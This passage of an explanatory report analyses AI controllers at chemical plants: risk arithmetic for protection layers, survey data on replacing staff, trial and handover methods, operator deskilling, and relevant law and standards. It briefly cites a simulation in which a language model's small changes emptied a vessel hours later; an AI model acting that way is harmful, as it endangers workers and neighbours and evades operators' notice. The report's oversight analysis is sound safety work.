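At £1.8 million a death, that is worth about £1,600. Since the risk is at the top of the tolerable region, the owner might have to spend ten times as much, or £16,000. HSE also expects owners to subtract their own savings from the cost, and the avoided damage to the plant would be worth another $36,000. The owner would probably have to add a few fixed limits to the existing software, since these could well cost less than the two sums combined. The cost of a new control room building, however, would be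 grossly disproportionate to such a small benefit.

All these figures apply to one version of the AI. A supplier that runs a language model on its own servers may change the model without notice, and the new version could cause more demands than the old one. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording which version made each decision and testing every update on a set of past faults before it goes into use.

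### How far to trust the arithmetic

#### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one in ten failures of the safety system has a cause that also disables the relief valve, such as deposits that coat the thermometer and block the valve. The chance that both fail is then about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, instead of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Even the conventional reactor would explode about once in 100,000 years, with no safety margin left.

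Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. *All Measures Necessary* gives the example of a tank with an alarm at a high level and an automatic shutdown at a higher one. Both use the same sensor, so they are really one layer of protection. The same is true of an AI controller and a validator that rely on one thermometer.

HSE found errors of this sort when it reviewed early analyses of fuel tanks after Buncefield. According to the fuel storage guidance, some analysts had ignored shared causes, counted the same operator twice, or been too optimistic about human error.

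#### Invented frequencies

Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts pick failure rates from published lists and never check them against their own plant. A relief valve in clean gas is much more reliable than one in acid. The 1 in 100 chance of failure used for the reactor's relief valve would be too optimistic if the pipe to it had an ordinary shut-off valve that someone could leave closed. Several companies found such valves closed by mistake 1% to 4% of the time, even though tags marked them as secured open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidebook therefore settled on a 1 in 10 chance of failure for a relief valve with a shut-off valve in its pipe, until a site can prove that its own rate is lower. With that figure, every explosion in the first table becomes ten times as frequent.

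Any of the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors don't reliably cancel out, because a company that neglects its alarms probably neglects its valves too. If all four figures for the conventional reactor were ten times too low, it would explode once in 100 years instead of once in a million years.

The comparison between two arrangements is more trustworthy than either result. An explosion is 100 times as frequent with the AI that has no access to the safety system as with conventional control. Because the safety system and relief valve are the same in both cases, this factor depends only on how many demands the AI causes and whether the operator can still respond. If the AI caused no more demands than the controller it replaced, the increase would be tenfold, all of it due to losing the operator. Nobody has measured the AI's demand rate or the operator's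 ability to respond on a plant like this, so an owner would do well to try several values for each before deciding.

#### Disasters too rare to check

Calculations of very rare failures are hard to check directly, but the nuclear industry's record offers a rough test. Companies had to show that a reactor core would melt down no more than once in a million years of operation. Bridges and colleagues count about 9,000 years of operation across all reactors and five publicly known meltdowns, or one every 1,800 years. (They count eight in total, but say three occurred in countries without open reporting.) Their figure for years of operation is probably too low, but doubling it would still leave meltdowns nearly 300 times as frequent as calculated.

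They conclude that any calculated frequency below once in 10,000 years, including the reactor's limit of once in 100,000 years, is "meaningless", because mistakes by the people who run and maintain the plant will outweigh everything in the calculation. An owner can still use the method to choose between arrangements, but a result just inside the limit doesn't prove that the plant is safe.

Analysts can also misjudge how bad an accident would be. Before Buncefield, most would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a fire and perhaps one death, not a massive explosion. But Bridges and colleagues think overestimates are more common. Some analysts assume a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes its limit, although a sound one should withstand about three times that pressure. This leads companies to buy safety systems they don't need.

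#### Frequent demands and part-time control

Simple multiplication overestimates the danger if an AI controller causes demands on the safety system very often. At ten demands a year, it predicts that the reactor would explode once in 1,000 years (10 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if engineers test the safety system once a year, a 1 in 100 chance of finding it broken means that it breaks about 0.02 times a year, and it can't let through more accidents than that. The reactor would therefore explode once in 5,000 years (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year). That is a fifth of the risk first calculated, although ten shutdowns a year would probably end the project anyway.

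A more dangerous error is to assume that an AI's mistakes are harmless if it controls a batch reactor's cooling only outside the critical period. Bridges and colleagues describe an eight-hour batch in which loss of cooling can cause a runaway only during a critical two hours. If an AI controlled the cooling for the other six and left the cooling water too warm or a valve nearly closed, the fault could still be there when the critical period began. The owner would have to check the cooling before each critical period to rule this out.

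### The safety case for autonomy

The worked example assumes that AI causes more demands than the control it replaces. This assumption is a reasonable precaution when AI replaces a simple temperature loop, but it may be wrong when AI takes over work that people do by hand.

The operators at Yokkaichi used to make some 35,000 valve adjustments a year. If they made a dangerous mistake only once in 100,000 adjustments, they would still cause 0.35 demands on the safety system a year, more than three times the figure for the reactor's ordinary control system. An AI that caused one demand every ten years would be a clear improvement. People also get tired, as the operators at Texas City did, and they can't react to a grid failure that is over in 90 seconds. Most of the failures that Wen and colleagues studied involved human factors, but these included overreliance on automation, so they support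 the case for better automation only if operators know when to distrust it.

Steadier control would also mean fewer shutdowns and therefore fewer start-ups, which are among the most dangerous times at a plant. But a layer-of-protection analysis barely captures this benefit. The analyst must assume at least 0.09 demands a year from an AI controller in the basic control system, as from any other ordinary controller. The rule is sensible for a technology with a short record, but it could make a very good AI controller look no safer than an average conventional one.

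The strongest argument for autonomy is that it can remove people from danger. A driverless truck has no driver who could be killed in a crash, and an explosion at a chemical plant is less likely to kill workers if they spend less time near the reactor. Analysts who follow Bridges and colleagues' guidance assume that somebody is always present in a normally occupied area, but they use a probability of 0.1 for a remote area where people spend less than an hour a day. Changing an area from the first kind to the second would therefore cut the risk to workers tenfold.

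The reduction disappears if an alarm sends people to investigate. Bridges and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind have usually proved wrong in real disasters, because people were there to deal with the problem. In one accident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, supervisors and engineers were present. An autonomous plant that is empty on most days may be crowded when it fails, unless its owner forbids staff to approach while something is wrong.

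Removing people also can't make up for a much more dangerous controller. If explosions become 100 times as frequent, as in the worked example, a worker would have to cut their time near the reactor from eight hours a day to less than five minutes to be as safe as before. The neighbours would gain nothing, since they would still be at home. HSE tells its inspectors to count any risk that a safety measure transfers to other people, so an owner can't claim the benefit to workers and ignore the extra danger to neighbours.

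If an AI controller reduced the risk for everyone, a British company might have to adopt it. HSE expects companies to use new safety technology unless they can show unequivocally that the cost is grossly disproportionate. But it also expects them to be cautious when the uncertainty is large or an accident could kill many people, and at present both are true of AI controlling a large chemical reactor.

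## When is AI good enough to take over from experienced staff?

In its 2019 survey, Siemens gave executives two hypothetical cases in which an AI competed with experienced employees. Most executives wanted the AI to do better than the employees before it replaced them, and Siemens considered this less than rational. But equal accuracy is enough only if the AI's mistakes do no more harm than people's, and a trial of a year or two can't show that.

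### How much better the AI had to be

In the first case, a group of senior employees meets every morning, predicts how the day will go and adjusts the operation's settings by hand. Its predictions are useful half the time. An AI called AI-Sim makes the same kind of predictions continuously, using a digital twin of the whole operation. Siemens asked how accurate AI-Sim would have to be for the executives to let it replace the group and control the settings autonomously.

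| Accuracy required of the AI | All respondents | Energy respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the same as the employees | 10% | 7% |
| 60% | 48% | 62% |
| 70% | 22% | 19% |
| 80% | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Would never hand over control | 1% | 0% |

Only one executive in ten would switch to AI that was just as accurate as experienced staff, and almost half wanted it to be slightly better. Another 41% either wanted at least 70% or would never hand over control, though very few refused outright.

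Energy executives were easier to satisfy, with 69% willing to accept 50% or 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% of everyone else. This gap is too large to be chance. Yet they were less likely than the others to expect AI to control their high-value assets, so their low expectations don't seem to come from demanding more accuracy. Europeans wanted the most accuracy, with 57% asking for more than 60%, compared with roughly 40% in North America and Asia-Pacific.

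Siemens also asked how long AI-Sim would have to keep up the required performance. Opinions varied widely, and each of the five options, from less than a month to more than two years, was chosen by between 7% and 38% of respondents. A fifth of the executives would hand over control to an AI that was 50% to 70% accurate after less than six months. Siemens called them "fast adopters" and judged them "likely more confident than reckless", because 74% said their organisations had all the skills to manage AI's current safety risks, compared with 53% of the whole sample. But executives rated their own organisations, so reckless ones might well have given the same answer.

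### An AI against a head of operations

In the second case, an AI called Maintain-AI recommends an immediate, expensive refurbishment of important machines and warns that delay will quickly increase the risk of a much costlier repair. It was trained on 20 years of performance records from the manufacturer, and it beat the company's best people in a year-long pilot. The head of operations, who has 20 years of experience, has inspected the machines and insists that the work can wait for at least a year.

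Fifty-six per cent of the executives thought their organisation would side with the AI, and 44% with the head of operations. The share expecting it to side with the AI was 49% in Europe and 60% in Asia-Pacific. Siemens thought the 44% figure might reflect bias against AI.

The pilot does favour the AI. On yes-or-no questions, the records of the AI and the company's experts can differ only where the two disagree. Suppose they assessed 100 machines, disagreed about 15, and the AI was right about nine of those. If the two were equally good, the AI would still do at least that well about 30% of the time by luck. Executives would therefore want to know how many disagreements the pilot included, which Siemens didn't specify. A year-long pilot would also have had little time to test claims that work could wait a year.

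An executive could follow the AI's advice without thinking it was probably right. If refurbishment costs $1 million and prevents a breakdown that would cost $5 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a breakdown is above 20%. An executive who was 70% sure that the head of operations was right should still pay for the work, because that leaves a 30% chance of a breakdown. If refurbishment cost nearly as much as a breakdown, an executive could prefer the head of operations' advice without being biased. Maintain-AI also only gives advice, so the 56% who sided with it wouldn't necessarily let an AI control the machines.

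### Should equal accuracy be enough?

Siemens argued that a rational executive would switch to AI-Sim as soon as it matched the employees, because this would free them for other work. The AI was already in place, so its purchase price didn't matter. Siemens thought respondents could reasonably assume that running the AI cost less than the employees' time, though the question did not mention this.

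The argument also assumes that the AI's mistakes are no more expensive than the employees'. Suppose the group makes 250 decisions a year, gets half of them wrong, and loses $10,000 on each mistake. The yearly loss is 125 × $10,000 = $1.25 million. Now suppose the AI makes just as many mistakes, but one in 1,000 of them causes $20 million of damage. Its average mistake costs:

0.999 × $10,000 + 0.001 × $20 million = $29,990

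The AI would then lose about $3.75 million a year, three times as much as the employees, despite being equally accurate. To break even, its share of wrong decisions would have to be:

employees' share of wrong decisions × cost of their average mistake ÷ cost of the AI's average mistake = 0.5 × 10,000 ÷ 29,990 = 0.167

It would therefore need to be about 83% accurate.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes a year | AI's expected yearly loss | Employees' yearly loss |
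|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 60% | 100 | $3.00 million | $1.25 million |
| 70% | 75 | $2.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 83% | 42 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 90% | 25 | $0.75 million | $1.25 million |

Labour savings make little difference to how accurate the AI needs to be. If replacing the morning meeting saved $150,000 a year, the AI would still need to be 81% accurate. On these figures, the executives who wanted 60% set the threshold too low.

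With other figures, Siemens' standard would be too strict. Employees can also make disastrous mistakes, as the operators at Texas City did when they overfilled the tower. If one in 1,000 of the employees' mistakes cost $20 million and none of the AI's did, the employees' mistakes would cost $3.75 million a year, while those of an AI that was wrong every day would cost $2.5 million. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for the decision because it gives a wasted tonne of steam the same weight as a wrecked plant.

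Protection layers can make Siemens' argument nearly true. If fixed limits and a separate safety system turned each $20 million disaster into a $100,000 shutdown, the AI's average mistake would cost $10,090, and the AI would need to be just over 50% accurate. An owner could therefore accept a less accurate AI on a well-protected plant, provided the risk of death also stayed within the limits.

### Are people unfair to algorithms?

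Gerhard Kress, a vice president at Siemens's rail business, said that people are used to human failure but expect machines not to make mistakes. "If we hand something over to machines, we expect it to be significantly better," he said. Psychologists have found good evidence that people judge algorithms more harshly than they judge other people.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms predicted 10% more accurately than people on average. The researchers ran five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, to find out why people often prefer human forecasters anyway.

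In the first experiment, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been, using real data from the students' applications, such as test scores and work experience. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the correct answers. A second group saw a statistical model's predictions instead, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for ten more predictions, and earned $1 for each one that was close enough.

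The model outperformed people in all five experiments. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A long trial at a plant could similarly reduce staff's support for the AI, even if it performs better than they do, because it gives them many chances to see it go wrong.

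In these experiments, however, a bad prediction could cost a participant at most a dollar. At a plant, one strange mistake may justify a large loss of confidence. An operator who sees an AI try to draw more liquid out of a leaking drum learns that the AI can misinterpret a leak, and an average score would not show this.

Professional training doesn't seem to make people much less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared members of the public with people at West Point, the US military academy, who received advice from a decision-support program. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and the West Point group did so 44.4% of the time. Participants couldn't check the advice by eye in the harder rounds, so some rejections may have been reasonable guesses rather than prejudice.

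Employees may also have good personal reasons to overrule a better algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which highly skilled workers disagree with the algorithm more often because they have better information. Overruling it therefore makes a worker look skilled, and workers sometimes do so even when their information is worse than the algorithm's. This is rational for the worker but makes the employer's forecasts less accurate. In Siemens' maintenance case, a head of operations who always agreed with Maintain-AI might find it hard to show that the company still needed to pay for the role.

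Letting staff influence the result may be enough for them to accept AI control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) conclude from three experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A plant could let operators adjust the AI's temperature target by half a degree, within the fixed limits. The benefits of getting staff to use the AI could be large. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors, though those firms may simply have been better managed.

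### What a trial can prove

A year is long enough to measure everyday accuracy. If AI-Sim makes one decision on each of 250 working days and gets 60% right, the margin of error is about six points, so AI-Sim is very probably better than employees who get 50% right. After one month, with 21 decisions, the margin would be 21 points, and the same result would be only weak evidence that AI-Sim is better.

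But a year-long trial is far too short to reveal rare disasters. In the earlier example, the AI makes 125 mistakes a year, and one in 1,000 is disastrous. The chance of a year without a disaster is therefore 0.999¹²⁵, or 88%. In most year-long trials, the AI would look exactly as good as the employees, although its expected loss is three times theirs. A fast adopter who ended the trial after six months would miss the problem 94% of the time.

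The rule of thumb used earlier for AI's short operating record shows how long a trial would have to be. If failures occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n plant-years is e⁻ʳⁿ. (Ten plants observed for three years make 30 plant-years.) The rule sets that chance at 5%:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trial with no failures | Plant-years | Highest plausible failure rate |
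|---|---|---|
| 35 days on one unit, as at Yokkaichi | 0.1 | About 31 a year |
| One year at one plant | 1 | 3 a year |
| One year at 30 plants | 30 | Once in 10 years |
| 300 years at 100 plants | 30,000 | Once in 10,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a company that had planned for 30 plant-years would need 47 to reach the same conclusion. Combining plants works only if they use the same controller in similar conditions. Running a hundred units on clean cooling water would not reveal a weakness that appears only when the water is dirty.

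No company can run a 30,000-year trial, but it may not need one. In the reactor example, the limit was one explosion in 100,000 years, and the safety system and relief valve each failed 1 time in 100. Together they stop all but one in 10,000 demands, so the AI would meet the limit if it caused no more than one demand every ten years. A trial could show this with 30 plant-years of operation without a demand, for example at ten reactors over three years. The engineers would still have to test the safety system and relief valve separately and make sure the AI could not interfere with either.

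Driverless cars show how much evidence a company can collect when it operates many similar machines. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that distance would equal about 1,500 years of continuous driving, compared with about 11 years of operation for the three AI-controlled units at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki.

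Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo can count them and compare its rate with that of human drivers, so it doesn't have to infer safety from a complete absence of accidents. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the upper limit on its rate would still be one per 90 million miles. A refinery owner has a harder task, because explosions are far rarer than car crashes and no two refineries are quite alike.

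### Simulation, shadow running and staged handover

Simulation can supply the missing years of operation. If a digital twin ran 1,000 times faster than the plant, 1,000 computers could simulate 30,000 years in about 11 days. Michael May, who led Siemens's work on data analytics and AI, said simulations are especially useful for preparing systems for anomalies that are rare in real data. But a twin can test the AI only against faults that somebody has modelled, however many years it simulates.

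A company can also run the AI alongside its staff, who stay in control while engineers compare the two sets of decisions. Siemens expected many organisations to do this until everybody was convinced. Its example was the DynaGridCenter, a German control centre for electricity transmission, where engineers were testing an AI-assisted system in parallel with a conventional one. The comparison costs little and puts the plant at no risk. Engineers learn most from the disagreements, which they can investigate one by one.

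Shadow running, in which the AI proposes actions but operators keep control, can't show what effect the AI's decisions would have had. If the AI proposes a cooling flow of 17 cubic metres an hour and the operator keeps it at 20, nobody learns whether 17 would have been safe. The plant also stays close to conditions the operators chose. In Alhazmi's simulation, a language model made five small changes that together emptied a vessel hours later. Shadow running would probably have missed this, because the operators would not have made the first change.

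Staged handover avoids this problem by giving the AI real control over a small range. The AI might first move the reactor's temperature by up to one degree during steady running, then by three, and only much later take part in start-ups. MIT Technology Review Insights similarly describes operators who spend less time approving routine actions and more time setting acceptable limits. Early mistakes should do little damage because the range is small. But each stage mainly provides evidence about its own range, so a thousand safe changes of one degree don't prove that a change of five degrees is safe. After a major update to the AI, the company would have to repeat at least some of the stages.

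Each method covers part of what the others miss, so a careful owner would use all three. The owner would still have to plan for a failure that none of them revealed, and the usual plan is for people to take over.

### Can staff still step in?

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why that plan is weaker than it looks. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs. One of these is taking over when the automation fails, usually when something is already wrong with the plant. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

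Losing practice affects how people handle the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new temperature smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. That operator also can't easily tell whether a temperature swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment.

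Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. In the simulated acetone plant, the failure of one pump stopped production in just under seven minutes, so an operator who needed 15 minutes to understand the situation would have been too late.

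#### Watching for rare failures

Constant attention is unlikely to solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She doubted that keeping a log would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

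Good automation can also hide a fault, as the reactor's temperature loop does when it opens the cooling valve further to offset fouling. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also monitor for unusual movements, such as a valve slowly opening for no obvious reason.

She thought people could not check a computer in real time if it makes better decisions than they do, because they have no better standard to judge it by. At most, operators can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. The staff at Yokkaichi faced this difficulty when the AI moved valves in ways they found strange and they phoned to ask whether they could stop it. The AI was right that time, but in another case the operators' unease might be the only warning of a real fault.

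Later research supports much of her argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study confirming that the longer people monitor a system that rarely fails, the worse they get at it. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), as automation increases, people and machines together perform routine tasks better, but people get worse at monitoring and at responding to failures. This can become a vicious circle in which staff lose the skills they need to take over.

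*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, and cites studies in which people who used AI for long periods lost skill, became less vigilant and relied on it too much. It adds that newcomers who use agents from the start may never acquire the skill. These findings cover many kinds of work, so they can't be used to predict how quickly a refinery's operators will get out of practice.

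#### Paying for practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses. The most reliable automation may require the most training, because real emergencies provide too little practice. If a crew has to take over from the reactor's AI once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will take over about once every five years. If the AI improves to one failure every ten years, each crew will wait an average of 50 years, which is longer than a career.

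Economists have begun to treat the skill workers need when AI fails as an investment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a firm that accepts lower output now to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds that skill.

The reactor example gives an idea of the costs and benefits. AI control earned an extra $1 million a year but caused one demand a year, and the operators were too out of touch to respond to the alarm. Suppose one hour of manual control in every twelve-hour shift restored their ability to deal with nine alarms in ten:

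- The owner would give up a twelfth of the AI's extra profit, or about $83,000 a year.
- The operators would prevent nine in ten of the yearly shutdowns, which cost $300,000 each, saving $270,000.
- The expected loss from explosions would fall from $20,000 to $2,000 a year.

Practising manual control would be worth more than three times its cost and would bring the frequency of explosions back to the limit of once in 100,000 years. Whether an hour a shift would be enough is unproven. Manual control has its own dangers, so practice would be better done during steady running than during a critical stage of a batch.

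Practice can't help with failures that develop in only a few seconds. Bainbridge concluded that the response to these must be automatic, whatever it costs. She thought nobody should build a plant if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

#### Does one decision-maker become redundant?

Siemens argued that a company wouldn't keep both AI-Sim and the employees for long. If they disagreed, somebody would have to choose between them, which could delay the work. One would probably come to dominate, making the other redundant. If they always agreed, paying for both would be a waste.

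This leaves out what can be learned from whether the AI and the employees agree. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they will be right in 94% of cases (0.64 ÷ 0.68). The other 32% of cases deserve a closer look, and on a slow process that may be well worth a delay. The benefit depends on both being fairly accurate, because if each were right only 50% of the time, their agreement on such questions would be worthless. The benefit would also shrink if the employees started copying the AI.

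People can also deal with events that nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to the tradition that Bainbridge started, criticises safety specialists for treating variation in how people work as a liability. It describes this variation as an indispensable asset, without which few of the specialists' own solutions would work. Operators who depart from the procedure may cause accidents or prevent them, so a company that replaces its operators loses this protection along with the risk.

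Siemens' calculation counts the employees' time as a saving from the first day, but some of the harm from losing them would appear only years later. A trial tests an AI while the people around it still know how to run the plant by hand. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The head of operations in Siemens' maintenance case had 20 years of experience. After 20 years of AI control, a plant would struggle to find a successor who could run it without the AI.

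## What do regulators, standards and insurers require?

No general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union bans owners from letting AI adjust a plant's settings. The most important laws predate AI controllers and hold the owner responsible for safety whatever controls the plant. Standards, written by expert committees, and official advice add detail. An owner has to follow a standard only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. Official advice is not binding, but after an accident a court may ask why the owner ignored it.

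### Process-safety law

OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety management rule in 1992 for sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the owner must assess in writing how the change affects safety, and must train the affected operators. Like-for-like replacements are exempt, but replacing a temperature control loop with a learned controller would hardly qualify. The owner must also analyse what would happen if the controls failed, and update that analysis at least every five years.

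OSHA's process safety management rule doesn't list staff cuts among the changes that need a review. After the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA add them, and that recommendation is still open. A refinery that replaced operators with AI would have to review the new system, but might not have to review the loss of the operators.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The COMAH regulations of 2015 also require operators of sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. The EU's Seveso III directive imposes much the same duty. These laws cover AI even without mentioning it, because an owner who installs it still has to keep the risk tolerable.

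### Safety standards

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe how to build a safety system. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. British and American regulators treat IEC 61511, or its American version, as good practice, so an owner who departs from it needs a convincing reason.

IEC 61511 lets owners use an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the requirements for safety systems, provided it is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. Owners therefore have a lot of freedom to use AI in the control system, but very little freedom to connect the AI in a way that would let it change a shutdown limit.

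AI inside the safety system is much harder to justify. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and at level 2 a function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 demands. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Designers can still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it. The entry covers software that works out how to correct faults, so it doesn't settle whether a neural network could decide when to shut down a reactor.

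IEC 61508 is a bigger obstacle because it calls for designers to trace safety software to written requirements and test it against them, which is hard with a learned rule that nobody can read.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. It sorts AI into three classes. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements.

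Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification with the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. It is meant to guide developers of safety systems and applies to all types of AI, with extra detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

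### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. They will have to manage the risks, document the system, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure that it is accurate and secure. These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, an ordinary plant owner's main duty under the Act is to help staff learn about AI, and the amended law doesn't set a specific level of knowledge.

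Many systems will remain exempt from the high-risk duties after the deadline. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the controller safer.

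#### Which plants does it cover?

The infrastructure rules cover water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, but not chemical plants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) limit the rules to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The guidelines also exclude oil refineries and the nuclear parts of power stations, which have their own laws. If they were in Europe, the AI-controlled units at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki would therefore not be covered, though a gas treatment plant like Fadhili could be.

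An AI that shuts down a pressurised chemical reactor could still count as high-risk from August 2028 under the Act's rules for regulated products. This is because EU law on pressure equipment covers devices that stop a vessel from exceeding its limits, and most of these need an independent assessment.

#### What is a safety component?

According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, AI can qualify as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only optimises performance or provides convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

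The table lists some of the Commission's draft examples, all of which assume that the owner is a critical company.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detects anomalies on an electricity grid and supports operators' decisions | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions such as grid stability |
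| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems stay in operation |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect problems but not act on them |

The grid software counts as high-risk and the patrol robot does not, although in both cases someone else takes the action. The Commission may reconcile the two classifications in its final version.

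The examples also show that a system's autonomy has little effect on its classification. Software that only advises grid operators can be high-risk, while an optimiser that changes set points by itself may fall outside the category. Suppliers can't avoid the duties just by having a person approve each decision. Nor can they do so by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess linked AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

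### Machines that learn

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers can't certify these components themselves. The manufacturer must also set limits that the machine may not exceed through learning, and the machine must record its safety-related decisions.

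A robot's safety guard that kept adjusting how close people could come would clearly be covered. It is less clear whether the wording covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, which is how many plants would prefer to use AI. Owners could also take on new duties, because anyone who substantially modifies a machine assumes the manufacturer's obligations for it.

The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules so that manufacturers wouldn't face two overlapping laws. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, points out that the effect will depend on what those requirements contain.

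### Nuclear plants and power grids

Nuclear regulators have examined AI autonomy more closely than most other regulators. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described four levels of use, from AI that gives people insight to AI that makes decisions without them, and warned that higher levels may need greater scrutiny. In 2024 it published joint principles with its British and Canadian counterparts that base the level of caution on both the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The plan and the principles are not law, but the NRC's rules for power reactors have long allowed only licensed operators to handle the controls, so an owner who wanted AI to control reactor power would need much more than a routine software approval.

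Enforceable reliability standards for the American grid require certified staff in the control rooms that run the transmission system, but they don't prevent automatic equipment from acting faster than those staff could. In 2025 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, issued guidance on AI that asks companies to match their precautions to the risk but adds no new legal duties. Grid operators who still approve the software's suggestions themselves are therefore doing so out of caution as well as to follow the rules.

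### Official advice on AI in industrial control

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is the most specific official text on AI in plant control, but the agencies state that it imposes no requirements. They advise against using language models for safety decisions because the models can produce plausible but false information, and they say that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

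Much of the guidance concerns what to arrange before anything goes wrong. Owners should:

- test the AI away from the live plant, then on realistic equipment, before it goes into production;
- decide in advance how poor its performance can get before conventional control takes over;
- add AI failures to their emergency procedures, including how to bypass the AI;
- log its decisions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's;
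- get contracts that let them switch AI features off and oblige the supplier to report signs that the AI may act wrongly.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI a lasting connection back in, a recommendation that is hard to combine with autonomous control. Such designs work for AI that predicts breakdowns or advises operators. But an AI that changes a set point every five minutes needs a way to send the new value back, and the owner has to protect that route.

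They also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards critical plants require, and that international AI standards mostly cover office systems. An owner who follows all of their advice may still have no recognised certificate to show a regulator.

### Two uses of AI on the same reactor

Suppose the owner of the stirred-tank reactor wants AI to adjust its temperature target by up to one degree, under a safety system that the AI can't access. Process-safety law requires the owner to review the change, update the hazard analysis and train the operators. The analysis should include any extra demands the AI places on the safety system. If the calculated risk stays tolerable, the law doesn't prohibit the change.

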